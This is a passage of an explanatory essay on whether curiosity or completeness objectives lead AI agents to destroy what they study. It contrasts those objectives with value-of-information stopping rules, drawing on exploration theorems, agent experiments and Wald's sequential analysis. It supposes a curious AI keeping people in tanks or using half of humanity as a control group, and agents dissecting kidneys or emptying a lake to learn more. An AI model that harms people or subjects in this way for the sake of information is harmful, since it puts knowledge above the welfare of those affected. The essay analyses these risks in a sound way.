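Alexander imagines the same thing happening to people. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and prod them to see what they do. In each case humanity survives, and the AI may learn more than it would by leaving people alone.

The chimpanzees in Musk's comparison are also an awkward precedent. People have preserved them, but Musk once observed that humans pushed other primates "into a very small habitat", as Axios reported. A protected zone prevents extinction but leaves chimpanzees with far less range than they would have had if humans had never become so capable.

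Musk wants more for humanity than a reserve, and he has started to name goals for AI other than curiosity. In a podcast interview released on 1 December 2026, summarised by 虎嗅网, he said that people should instil the value of freedom in AI, and suggested that it could aim to maximise humanity's overall freedom of action. An AI with that goal would have a reason not to put people in tanks, even if it could learn a lot from them there.

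## What have theorems and experiments on exploring agents shown?

No published experiment appears to have let an AI agent choose between observing something harmlessly and destroying it to learn more, so the argument about completeness objectives has never been tested directly. The indirect evidence comes from a theorem about agents that have to try everything, and from experiments on how simulated agents, language models and robots explore.

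### Agents that have to try everything

Most theory about learning from rewards assumes that an agent can reach any state of the world from any other, which means it can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They studied agents that explore only to earn more of an ordinary reward and are guaranteed to do well eventually.

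Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the *value* of a position is the average of the rewards still to come, with distant ones counting for less. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, with probability 1,

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{for every computable environment } \nu$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, $V^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected value, and $V^{*}$ is the expected value of the best possible strategy from the same position. The agent may do badly at first, but the gap between $V^{\pi}$ and $V^{*}$ must shrink to zero in any world that a computer could simulate.

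Even an agent stuck in a trap meets this guarantee, because no other agent could do better from there. The guarantee still forces agents to keep experimenting, as the example of a robot and an unmarked button shows.

1. Suppose the robot has pressed the button three times and never presses it again, though it keeps passing it.
2. Imagine a second world that is exactly like the real one until the fourth press, which brings the maximum reward forever.
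3. The robot never makes a fourth press, so its experience is the same in both worlds and it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second world, the robot could have a value of 1 by pressing the button, but its actual value stays below that.
5. A computer could simulate the second world, so the guarantee covers it, and the robot has broken the guarantee.

The same reasoning rules out stopping after any other number of presses, so the robot must press the button infinitely often. If each press has a 1% chance of wrecking the robot, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000, and it is certain to be wrecked eventually.

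The proof covers any course of action that a computer could specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. The agent can escape destruction only if opportunities for destruction disappear. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. A weaker guarantee, under which the gap shrinks only on average over the agent's lifetime, leads to nearly the same result.

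Step 4 depends on the assumption that nothing the agent does in the real world can bring near-maximal rewards forever, which the paper calls the No Heaven assumption. An agent that found a way to get such rewards could stop exploring. The existing agents with these guarantees explore so much that the theorem applies to them even without the assumption.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents Inq, an agent that explores more when it expects to gain more information. Its probability of exploring falls toward zero as it learns, but it may never stop exploring. For instance, an agent that explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ will explore about 14 times on average in its first million steps and about 28 times in its first trillion, and the total grows without limit.

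Inq's exploration method comes from the 2013 knowledge-seeking agent, which avoids traps. Unlike that agent, Inq plans each expedition over a limited number of steps. It ignores whatever it could have learned afterward, so a trap at the end doesn't lower the expedition's value.

An agent without the guarantee can decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. AIXI, the mathematical ideal of a reward-collecting agent, may do this. In a simplified example from the 2020 paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step, which may never come, and a reward of 1 from then on. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try would be worth at most 0.455, so the agent keeps choosing the first action. It accepts a small chance of missing something better, which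 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent can't do.

The problem is common among learning algorithms. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) says that most algorithms with formal performance guarantees essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours. Both groups propose agents that ask a mentor for help instead.

### From harm to the agent to harm to the subject

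The theorem is about an agent that destroys itself by accident, but the proof works for any event that would show up in the agent's record of its actions, observations and rewards. Dissecting a kidney is such an event, so an agent with the guarantee will eventually either dissect a kidney or permanently lose the chance to.

The theorem implies little about any particular kidney, because it puts no limit on how long the agent might take to get to it, and the kidney could wear out first. The result is more worrying for kidneys in general, because there will always be more of them.

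The agent in the theorem also has a different reason for dissecting the kidney. A completeness objective rewards an agent for learning the details inside, but the agent in the theorem cuts because it can't rule out that an enormous reward will follow. It would do so even if its only reward were for curing patients, so a task reward doesn't protect the subject from an agent that explores in this way. A task reward might protect the subject if the agent could earn the maximum reward and keep earning it, since the No Heaven assumption would then be false.

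### Curious agents in simulated worlds

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, observed this kind of accident in a small grid world with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. They ran agents with different rewards for 10,000 steps each. The agent rewarded only for information gain discovered the most, but it often slid off the ice into the lava because it kept trying to predict where it would slip. The slipping was random, so there was nothing more to learn from it. In theory, the 2013 agent would have recognised this, but the practical estimate of information gain used in this experiment did not distinguish randomness from what the agent had yet to learn.

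An agent rewarded only for control over what happened next stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded with the sum of the two rewards explored most of the world with fewer deaths per discovery. None of these agents was trying to get anything from the lava, and each restarted after dying, so the experiment provides little evidence about deliberate destruction.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) reports a result closer to the kidney example. An agent rewarded for information gain in a simulated diagnosis kept testing well after it was confident of the answer. Premise 2 predicts this, but the result doesn't show which tests the agent would choose if some were harmful.

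*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a thought experiment that comes closest to a choice between watching and dissecting. A machine has a display and an alarm that will ring once or never. The display shows digits that the agent controls and colours chosen at random. At the start, the agent must choose between two options. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently turns off the display, or it can keep the display and never get the answer.

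The agent can learn nothing from the display, because it already knows the rule behind it. An agent rewarded for surprise still does best by always keeping the display, however patient it is, because each random colour gives it 1 bit of surprise and the colours never stop. A reward for controlling what comes next also favours keeping the display, as does a reward for seeing rare things over 64 steps or more.

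An agent with one of these rewards might keep a kidney alive for its noise and never look inside. So knowing that an agent is "curious" isn't enough to predict whether it will take an irreversible step. Viteri and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possible worlds, total information gain without discounting rewards every real improvement in exploration. By their definition, an agent has explored completely if its records could be used to reproduce what any other strategy would have observed, whether or not the machine still works afterwards.

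### Language models that explore too little

For language models, researchers have mostly worried about the opposite problem. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) introduced a test called Task2Quiz. They built 30 text-game environments and gave models 224 tasks that together led them to every reachable room and object, then asked 1,967 questions about what was there.

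Task success was a poor predictor of knowledge. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B completed 34% and answered 59% correctly. Models did worst on questions about properties they could discover only through interaction, such as whether a box is locked. GPT-5.1 got 36% of these right, compared with 63% of questions about where things were.

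Liu and colleagues conclude that models explore too little because their training rewards finishing tasks quickly. The scores support this only indirectly, since the quiz makes allowances for evidence that a model never had the chance to see, and a low score could therefore also reflect poor memory or reasoning. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, a paper from April 2026, finds instead that models consistently come across relevant, unexpected information and then ignore it.

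In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured exploration more directly. They put models into three text games with no task and up to 100 steps to look around. They scored the fraction of each game's checkpoints, such as rooms, objects and actions that work, that the model covered. They then gave the model's notes to a small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how much the notes changed its success at later tasks.

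| Explorer | Checkpoints covered | Change in later task success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training Qwen3-4B on tasks made it explore less. Ye and colleagues then rewarded it for coverage in one practice run for every five on tasks. Its average task success rose from 74% to 77%, and to 80% when it could explore first. Developers therefore have a practical reason to reward coverage, even if they care only about tasks.

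That reward is the fraction $K/N$ from the kidney example, with $N$ fixed in advance. A model can't raise it by destroying what it hasn't seen, and the reward stops rising once the model has completed a fairly short list of checkpoints. But it doesn't penalize damage. Checkpoints in one game include melting substances, and those in another include recipes that use up their ingredients. Models are prompted to keep track of which actions are irreversible, but also not to assume what an action does and to "execute it and observe the actual result", which is reasonable advice in a game that anyone can restart. The paper doesn't report how often models chose actions they couldn't undo, or whether they tried harmless ones first.

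### Agents with real instruments

An AI agent has already made destructive measurements on real samples. In *PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 ran an instrument that knocks atoms off a surface with a beam of ions and identifies them. Each measurement uses up the spot it examines. The agent made 35 measurements on four thin films of tungsten oxide in 8.1 hours, the last 28 without help from an operator.

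The agent rejected five measurements and repeated them on spare spots reserved in the plan. After a fault in the ion source, one repeat was about 30% too weak, and the agent paused and called the operator instead of using up more of the film. Its results matched measurements the researchers had hidden from it, including the order of the films by oxygen content.

This agent had access to an instrument that consumes the sample it measures, so Premise 4 is realistic. But people had chosen the destructive method, approved the plan and defined what would count as an answer. The agent couldn't choose a gentler instrument, and it wasn't rewarded for learning more than the researchers had asked. Its restraint shows that an agent can follow a sensible plan for using up a sample, but this agent never had to choose whether to use it up.

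The agent in *HERA* (2026) was similarly cautious with a quantum device. It was instructed to stop if it had any concern about the device, and it stopped when a leakage current rose unusually fast, even though the voltages were within the safety limits. It resumed after the operator decided the leakage was acceptable.

Robots often have to handle an object to learn its weight or friction, and *Active Visual Perception* (2025) warns that this can damage the object or change it irreversibly. Experimenters usually treat such damage as a failure. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), for example, a robot moving among unfamiliar bottles commits a violation if it tips one too far. The robot in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) sets its own practice goals, but these are mostly pulling and lifting things, along with opening, pushing and placing them.

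In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter* (2025), people, rather than an exploring agent, steered a robot arm into a plastic cup and a cardboard tea box until each was badly damaged. They did this three times to find out how much force the robot should never use. *Poke and Strike* (2025) comes closer to rewarding a task-sufficient model. Its robot pokes an object before striking it, and gets more reward for learning the properties that most affect the strike.

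A direct test would not be hard to build. In a text game, an agent could study a simulated kidney with scans that reveal 900 facts and a scalpel that reveals the other 100. Researchers could train one copy of the agent with a reward for the fraction of facts it knows and another with a reward for choosing the right treatment, then count how often each used the scalpel and check whether it finished the scans first. They would also need a version in which cutting reveals nothing, to distinguish agents that cut for information from those that try every tool.

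## When does the value of information say to stop learning?

An agent rewarded for completeness has no reason to stop while anything is left to learn. Decision theorists value an observation only by how much they expect it to improve a decision, which gives an agent that follows this rule a reason to stop. An observation that can't change the decision is worth nothing, and the agent should not make one whose drawbacks outweigh its value.

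The only sure way to find out whether a signal flare works is to burn it. Suppose a factory offers a buyer a batch of 1,000 flares. The batch has a 90% chance of being sound, with each flare 2% likely to fail, and a 10% chance of being faulty, with each flare 20% likely to fail. The buyer makes $10,000 by accepting a sound batch, loses $40,000 by accepting a faulty one, and makes nothing by rejecting. Each test burns one flare and costs $20. For simplicity, the payoffs don't depend on how many flares the buyer tests.

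### What an answer is worth

With no tests, accepting the batch is worth $5,000 on average (90% of $10,000 minus 10% of $40,000). Rejecting it is worth $0, so the buyer should accept.

Now suppose the buyer could ask a clairvoyant, an idea that the decision analyst Ronald Howard used in 1966 to explain the value of information. The clairvoyant says truthfully whether the batch is sound. The buyer would then accept every sound batch and reject every faulty one, which is worth $9,000 on average. The difference, $4,000, is the *expected value of perfect information*:

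$$\text{EVPI} = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,\max_a U(a,\theta)\;-\;\max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,U(a,\theta)$$

$\theta$ is the true state of the batch, $a$ is what the buyer does, and $U$ is the resulting payoff. In the first term the buyer learns the state before acting, and in the second the buyer acts without knowing it.

No test can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer, which is worth $4,000 here. At $20 a flare, burning more than 200 flares would cost more than that. The buyer can work out this limit without knowing how good the test is.

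Real tests give imperfect answers. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) described how to value such a test before running it, a procedure they called "preposterior analysis". The decision maker works out the best action after each possible result, then averages the payoffs. The calculation for a test of one flare follows.

1. The flare works 96.2% of the time. The chance that the batch is faulty then falls from 10% to 8.3%, and accepting is worth $5,842.
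2. The flare fails 3.8% of the time. The chance that the batch is faulty jumps to 53%. Accepting would now lose $16,316 on average, so the buyer rejects and gets nothing.
3. The average over both results is 96.2% of $5,842, or $5,620.
4. Without the test the buyer expected $5,000, so the test is worth $620.

This is the *expected value of sample information*. With $y$ for the result of the test:

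$$\text{EVSI} = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid y)\,U(a,\theta)\;-\;\max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,U(a,\theta)$$

Burning the first flare costs $20 and gives the buyer information worth $620, so the buyer should burn it. The table shows the value of larger tests and the best cutoff for accepting the batch at each test size.

| Flares burned | Accept if no more than | Value of the test | Cost | Net gain |
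|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 fail | $620 | $20 | $600 |
| 10 | 1 fails | $2,351 | $200 | $2,151 |
| 20 | 1 fails | $3,184 | $400 | $2,784 |
| 29 | 2 fail | $3,613 | $580 | $3,033 |
| 50 | 4 fail | $3,897 | $1,000 | $2,897 |
| 100 | 8 fail | $3,995 | $2,000 | $1,995 |
| 200 | 16 fail | just under $4,000 | $4,000 | just under $0 |

If the buyer must choose the number of flares in advance, 29 is best, though 30 is only about $6 worse. Going from 29 to 50 would make the decision a little safer, but it would add $284 of value for $420 worth of flares.

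### Why free information never makes a decision worse

The buyer stops at 29 only because flares cost money. If tests cost nothing and used nothing up, running more would never be a mistake. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a 1967 note answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is also correct relative to its own evidence.

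Good's proof compares choosing now with looking first. Write $EU(a \mid y)$ for the expected payoff of action $a$ after result $y$. Then

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\max_a EU(a \mid y)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_y P(y)\,EU(a \mid y)$$

On the right, the decision maker must pick one action for all possible results, while on the left they pick the best action for each result separately. Picking separately can't do worse, because they can still choose the same action every time. Ahmed and Salow give a tax example in *Don't Look Now*: a government that can choose the best tax regime for each American state will raise at least as much total income as one that must impose a single regime on all of them.

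For one flare, the left side is $5,620 and the right side is $5,000. The two sides are equal only if some action is best whatever the result, in which case the information can't change the decision.

Others found the argument before Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces a version of it to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had written another version in a note that stayed unpublished for decades.

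The theorem holds only if the observation uses up nothing of value, including time and other opportunities. The decision maker also has to update probabilities correctly and then choose the best action. And, as Ahmed and Salow stress, making the observation must not change anything that affects whether the available actions succeed.

A biopsy breaks that last condition. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to operate on a kidney or leave it alone. If the biopsy scars the kidney, leaving it alone afterwards gives a worse result than leaving it alone without the biopsy would have. So Good's theorem does not justify measurements that damage the subject, even if they are free. It does justify harmless scans, at least when they are free, and an agent that follows it may keep scanning long after the scans have stopped being useful, which is wasteful at worst.

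Philosophers disagree about how far the theorem holds. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who could first read a free summary that names the murderer and so spoils the novel. Wheeler replies that learning has a hidden downside in supposed exceptions like this, and that the sensible response is to include it in the calculation. In practice, both would give the reader the same advice. The biopsy is the same kind of case because the measurement spoils one of the options.

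Ahmed and Salow have a stranger example. A clock has one hand and no markings, and the hand can point in any of 60 directions, which the experimenters have numbered. An observer can judge the direction only to within one place either side. Two bets are on sale for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the number is odd and one that pays $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53, a look leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of those are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. The observer who looks will buy the losing bet wherever the hand points, so it would be better not to look. The example relies on the disputed idea that people can have evidence without being able to tell what it is. Otherwise, the observer would know that the possibilities were 52, 53 and 54, and could work out that the hand was at 53.

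### How a Navy captain's complaint led to sequential analysis

A buyer who commits to burning 29 flares will sometimes waste most of them. If the first four all fail, the batch is almost certainly faulty, and there is little point in burning the other 25. This problem arose on a much larger scale with real ammunition during the Second World War.

W. Allen Wallis directed research at the Statistical Research Group, a Columbia University team that did calculations for the American military. *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes his 1980 recollections. The standard way to test new ordnance was to fire a preset number of rounds, often thousands. An officer told Wallis that someone wise and experienced could often see within a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that the new design was much better or much worse than hoped. The officer wanted a mechanical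 rule for when to stop. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) identifies him as Captain Garret Schuyler of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance.

Wallis worked on the idea with the economist Milton Friedman, who had joined the group in 1943. Friedman thought it might well be bigger than any idea either of them would have again. They also suspected that the mathematics was beyond them, or at least beyond Wallis, so they gave the problem to their colleague Abraham Wald, knowing that they might get little credit for it. Wald was unenthusiastic. The next day he phoned to say that the idea made sense but that he expected such tests to be less powerful than the existing ones. The day after that, he phoned again to say that the tests existed, that they were more powerful, and that he could tell Wallis and Friedman how to make them.

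Wald's method is called the *sequential probability ratio test*. After each shot the tester calculates how likely the results so far would be if the batch were faulty, divided by how likely they would be if it were sound:

$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{faulty})}{P(x_i \mid \text{sound})}$$

Here $x_i$ is the result of shot $i$. The tester accepts the batch if $\Lambda_n$ falls below a lower limit, rejects it if $\Lambda_n$ rises above an upper limit, and otherwise fires again.

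With the flares, each one that works multiplies the ratio by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, and each one that fails multiplies it by 0.20/0.02, or 10. It takes about 11 working flares to cancel out one failure. This suggests a rule simple enough to write on the crate:

- Accept the batch after 17 flares if none has failed.
- Each failure adds 12 flares to the test (the one that failed, plus 11 more to make up for it).
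- Reject the batch at the fourth failure.

Wald's full test would also change the number of failures needed for rejection as testing continued. Even this simplified version beats the best fixed test on every measure.

| | 29 flares, fixed in advance | Deciding after each flare |
|---|---|---|
| Average number burned | 29 | 21.6 |
| Sound batches rejected | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Faulty batches accepted | 5.2% | 3.2% |
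| Net gain | $3,033 | $3,314 |

About 71% of sound batches pass after 17 flares, with no need to test more. The rule uses some of that saving to test extra flares from doubtful batches, where a few more results are likely to matter. Manufacturers already had a crude version of this rule. Wojton and colleagues credit Dodge and Romig, who in 1929 proposed taking a small first sample and then a larger one only if the quality looked borderline.

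### How much testing Wald saved

In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. The size of the saving depends on how reliable the test has to be. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, worked it out for an idealised case in which evidence arrives continuously, like a steady signal with random noise on top. Let $\alpha$ be the permitted probability of each kind of mistake. In suitable units, the fixed test needs a sample of size $T$, and the sequential test needs $\eta$ on average:

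$$T = \left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\right)^2 \qquad\qquad \eta = \frac{1-2\alpha}{2}\,\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. With a 5% chance of each mistake, $T$ is 2.71 and $\eta$ is 1.32, so the sequential test needs 51% less data. With a 20% chance it needs 41% less, and with a 1% chance it needs 58% less. Doerks and colleagues prove that the saving always lies between 36% and 75% and grows very slowly as the test gets stricter. Saving 70% would require an error rate of about one in five million.

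These figures assume the tester is equally worried about both mistakes. If one mistake must be much rarer than the other, the saving can almost disappear under whichever hypothesis takes longer to test. The figures are also averages. An unlucky tester can use more samples than the fixed test would have, and the flare buyer could burn as many as 53 flares.

The wartime authorities thought the savings important enough to keep the method secret for a time. It later spread to medicine, where stopping early can spare patients a treatment that doesn't work. Wojton and colleagues find that the American military, which prompted the invention, now underuses it. Military test plans often fix the number of trials long in advance, and sometimes nobody can score one trial before the next is due to begin.

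In conventional statistical tests, checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good enough makes false alarms more common, unless the tester allows for the repeated checks. People sometimes call this cheating, and for those tests the complaint is fair. Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that the reason for stopping usually doesn't matter to someone who works with the probability that the batch is faulty. Seventeen good flares in a row are the same evidence whether the buyer planned to burn 17 or ran out of time.

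### Why the next observation is not enough to go on

The stopping rule is often stated as "stop when the downsides of the next observation outweigh its value." Taken literally, this can make a learner stop much too soon.

If the first seven flares all work, the chance that the batch is faulty is now 2.6%. If the eighth then failed, the buyer would only just prefer to reject the batch, so testing it is worth $14, less than the $20 it costs. Under the literal rule, the buyer should accept the batch now. But a 2.6% chance of losing $40,000 is an expected loss of $1,046, and the buyer can remove most of it. Continuing with the rule on the crate would cost about $260 in flares on average and leave the buyer roughly $580 better off after paying for them. The eighth flare is worth burning because its result, combined with those of the nine or more that follow, could change the buyer's decision.

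The rule should therefore be to stop when no plan for further observations, however long, is worth more than its expected cost. By that rule, the buyer should stop after 17 flares if none has failed. The chance that the batch is faulty is then 0.35%, so even knowing for certain whether it is faulty would be worth only $141, the price of seven flares. The buyer would also need to see at least two failures in further tests before changing their mind.

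Finding the best plan can be hard because the learner has to consider what it would do after every possible sequence of results. The usual method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the points where the learner would certainly stop. A computer can do this easily for two hypotheses and one kind of test, but it would have to approximate for a whole kidney and a laboratory full of instruments. A learner that approximated by looking only one step ahead might accept a faulty kidney, much as the buyer would accept a faulty batch.

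### What the buyer never finds out

Suppose the factory gives the testing to an AI and rewards it for every fact it learns about the batch. The AI can learn whether a flare works only by burning it, so it burns all 1,000. It then has a complete record of which flares worked, but none are left to use. Burning them costs $20,000, five times what perfect information about the batch is worth.

The two goals also require different amounts of information. The buyer only needs to know whether the batch is sound, and at the start there are just 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that. The results for all 1,000 flares contain about 200 bits on average. Even after the AI is sure that the batch is sound, each further flare it tests gives it 0.14 bits, because it still can't tell which ones will fail. It keeps gaining information at this rate until the last flare, though none of it would change the buyer's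 decision.

When the buyer accepts the batch after 17 good flares, the other 983 are still in the crate. If the batch is sound, about 20 of them are probably duds, and the buyer doesn't know which. The buyer could learn more and still isn't certain, but stops testing because the decision is settled and more tests are unlikely to change it without using up too many flares.

The same reasoning rules out a biopsy to tell apart two causes of kidney failure that are treated with the same drug, as long as the calculation includes the biopsy's harm. If the causes needed different drugs, the biopsy might be worth its harm. Valuing information this way allows damage only when the information could improve the decision enough to justify it. Even the careful buyer burns about 20 flares.

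A designer who wants an AI to follow this rule would reward it for the payoff of the final decision, minus the cost of the observations, and would not reward knowledge for its own sake. Raiffa and Schlaifer's method requires the designer to supply the possible actions, the possible states of the world and their probabilities, the available experiments and their possible results, and a value for every combination of these. For flares, a paragraph is enough to specify them all. The answer would change if the stakes were high, the task were very broad, a harm had not been assigned a value, or the agent could choose for itself what it needs to learn.

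## Where does the value of information fail as a stopping rule?

The flare buyer stopped testing because each flare cost $20 and there was only one decision to make. With cheaper flares, higher stakes or more decisions, the buyer would have burned more of them under the same rule. An estimation problem makes it easy to calculate how many more.

Suppose a health agency wants to know the average mercury level in a lake's 1,000 fish, so that it can advise people how many to eat. Each test kills a fish. The levels have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, so the average of $n$ tested fish has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. An error in the average does harm in proportion to its square, at a rate of $k$ dollars, and each fish costs $c$ dollars. The expected total loss is

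$$L(n) = \frac{k\sigma^2}{n} + cn$$

The loss is smallest where its slope, $-k\sigma^2/n^2 + c$, is zero. That gives

$$n^* = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{c}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $k = 10{,}000$ and $c = 1$, the agency should test 100 fish. It then expects to lose $100 through errors and $100 in fish. In a lake of only 1,000 fish, the expected loss from errors would be slightly smaller, but the best $n$ would still be 100.

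### Harm that the agent doesn't count

Suppose the $1 covers only the laboratory's chemicals, and each dead fish also costs the lake and its anglers $24. The full cost is then $25 per fish, so the agency should test 20 fish, for a total loss of $1,000. An agent that counts only the $1 kills 100 fish. It calculates a total loss of $200, but the actual total is $2,600.

The agent overlooked 96% of the cost and killed five times as many fish as it should have. The square root reduces the effect of mistakes like this, but it doesn't limit the damage as $c$ approaches zero. At one cent a fish, the agent would test all 1,000. If the fish cost nothing, it would never have a reason to stop, because each one still improves the estimate a little. Although its only goal is good advice, the agent would then treat the lake much like an agent rewarded for a complete model, at least for mercury. Automation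 could cause this by making tests nearly free to run while each one still kills a fish.

The natural reply is that the designer gave the agent the wrong price, and that the rule works with the right one. Clinical trials support this. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, consider $N$ patients with a disease. Some try one of two treatments in a trial, and everyone else then gets whichever did better. If the benefit is the chance of a cure, the best number to put on the first treatment is approximately

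$$n_1^* = \sqrt{\frac{N A}{2B}}$$

Here $A$ reflects how much patients' responses vary and how likely the two treatments are to be equally good. $B$ is how much worse each participant can expect to do than a patient who gets the better treatment. If every cure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely for both treatments, $A$ and $B$ are both 1/6. For a disease with 1,000 patients, the trial should then have about 22 on each treatment. If taking part also harmed each participant by the equivalent of half a cure, $B$ would be four times as large and the trial would be half the size.

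The rule accounts for harm only after someone has chosen whose harm to include. *The value of information and optimal clinical trial design* takes a societal perspective, but a company that used the same method and counted only its own costs could design quite a different trial. Doctors already count the welfare of trial participants, but someone has to decide to include harm to fish, scrolls or cells and then assign it a value.

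### What high stakes can justify

Now suppose that $1 really is the full cost of a fish, but the lake feeds a city and $k$ is 1,000,000. The best $n$ rises from 100 to 1,000, which is every fish in the lake. If the advice concerns only this lake, a better calculation would account for the advice being useless once the fish are gone. But an agent might still find it worthwhile to empty the lake if the results will guide people at other lakes.

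Even so, the number of fish killed grows only with the square root of the stakes, so it rose tenfold when the stakes rose a hundredfold. In the simple version of the trial, about 45 participants are needed for a disease with 1,000 patients, or 4.5% of them, and about 1,400 for a disease with a million patients, or 0.14%. Under a completeness objective, the trial would enrol every patient in both cases.

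A designer can strengthen the restraint by raising the price per fish as the stock runs down. This is often realistic, since a lake replaces its first hundred fish more easily than its last hundred. If the harm from killing $n$ fish is half a cent times $n^2$, the best number to kill is still 100 at the lower stakes, but only 464 at the higher ones.

None of this protects a subject that exists only once. If there were many copies of the scroll PHerc. 1667, higher stakes might mean cutting open slightly more of them, but with one scroll the only choice is whether to cut it open. The rule says to do so if the benefit exceeds the harm, and the benefit rises in proportion to the stakes. Whatever finite value we assign to the harm of destroying a unique subject, high enough stakes will justify destroying it.

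A patient decision maker also has a reason to use up more of the subject now, because it has more future decisions to improve. Stallard and colleagues consider a second case with no fixed population, in which each patient counts $\lambda$ times as much as the one before. The effective population is then $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 1,000 when $\lambda$ is 0.999 and a million when it is 0.999999. The more patient planner, with the higher $\lambda$, runs a trial more than 30 times as large. Patience could instead lead a knowledge-seeking agent to spare a kidney.

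### How much a general agent has to know

If a hundred agencies all need the same average, $k$ is a hundred times as large, but the best $n$ is only ten times as large. If they need a hundred different facts, each requiring its own fish, the number of fish rises a hundredfold. Designing an AI to handle any request about kidneys is closer to the second case.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved how much such an agent would have to know. Their world has a finite number of states, and each action moves it from one state to another with fixed probabilities. A *world model* is an estimate of all these probabilities. The agent receives goals made up of steps, such as reaching a state, taking an action there and getting a certain result. A goal's depth, $m$, is its number of steps. The agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the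 best possible agent on every goal up to that depth.

The proof works out the model from the agent's choices. A medical version goes like this.

1. Let $p$ be the probability that a drug brings down the inflammation in an inflamed kidney by the next day.
2. Give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. At the start, it must commit to getting at most 10 successes in the next 50 treatments, or to getting more than 10.
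3. A competent agent commits to whichever is likelier. If it chooses "more than 10", it is acting as if $p$ is above about a fifth.
4. Raise the number from 10 to 11, then 12, and so on. If the agent changes its choice at around 15, then $p$ is about 0.3.
5. Do the same for every state, action and result.

With $\hat{p}$ for the estimate obtained in this way, the error is at most

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(m-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

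For $p = 0.3$ and an agent that does as well as possible, the estimate is within 0.065 of $p$ at a depth of 101 and within 0.0065 at a depth of 10,001. An agent that handles long enough goals must therefore have an accurate model of its world, even if it often fails. Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank with depth at about the predicted rate.

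Later work assumes less about the agent. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that far fewer goals are enough. Both papers also cover agents that choose partly at random.

For a broad enough task, then, a sufficient model has to be nearly complete, but only relative to a list of states someone has drawn up. If the list for a kidney is "healthy, inflamed, failing", the agent must know how likely the kidney is to move between these states, but it needn't know about the capillaries. Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states if none of its goals depend on the difference.

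The agent can also lack some of the knowledge on the list. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the error bound at a depth of 101 is about 0.0045, so the agent may not know that the event can happen. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model. When two features of the subject change in the same step, the agent doesn't need to know which one affects the other. Nayebi shows that it also doesn't need to know what would have happened to the same kidney under a different treatment.

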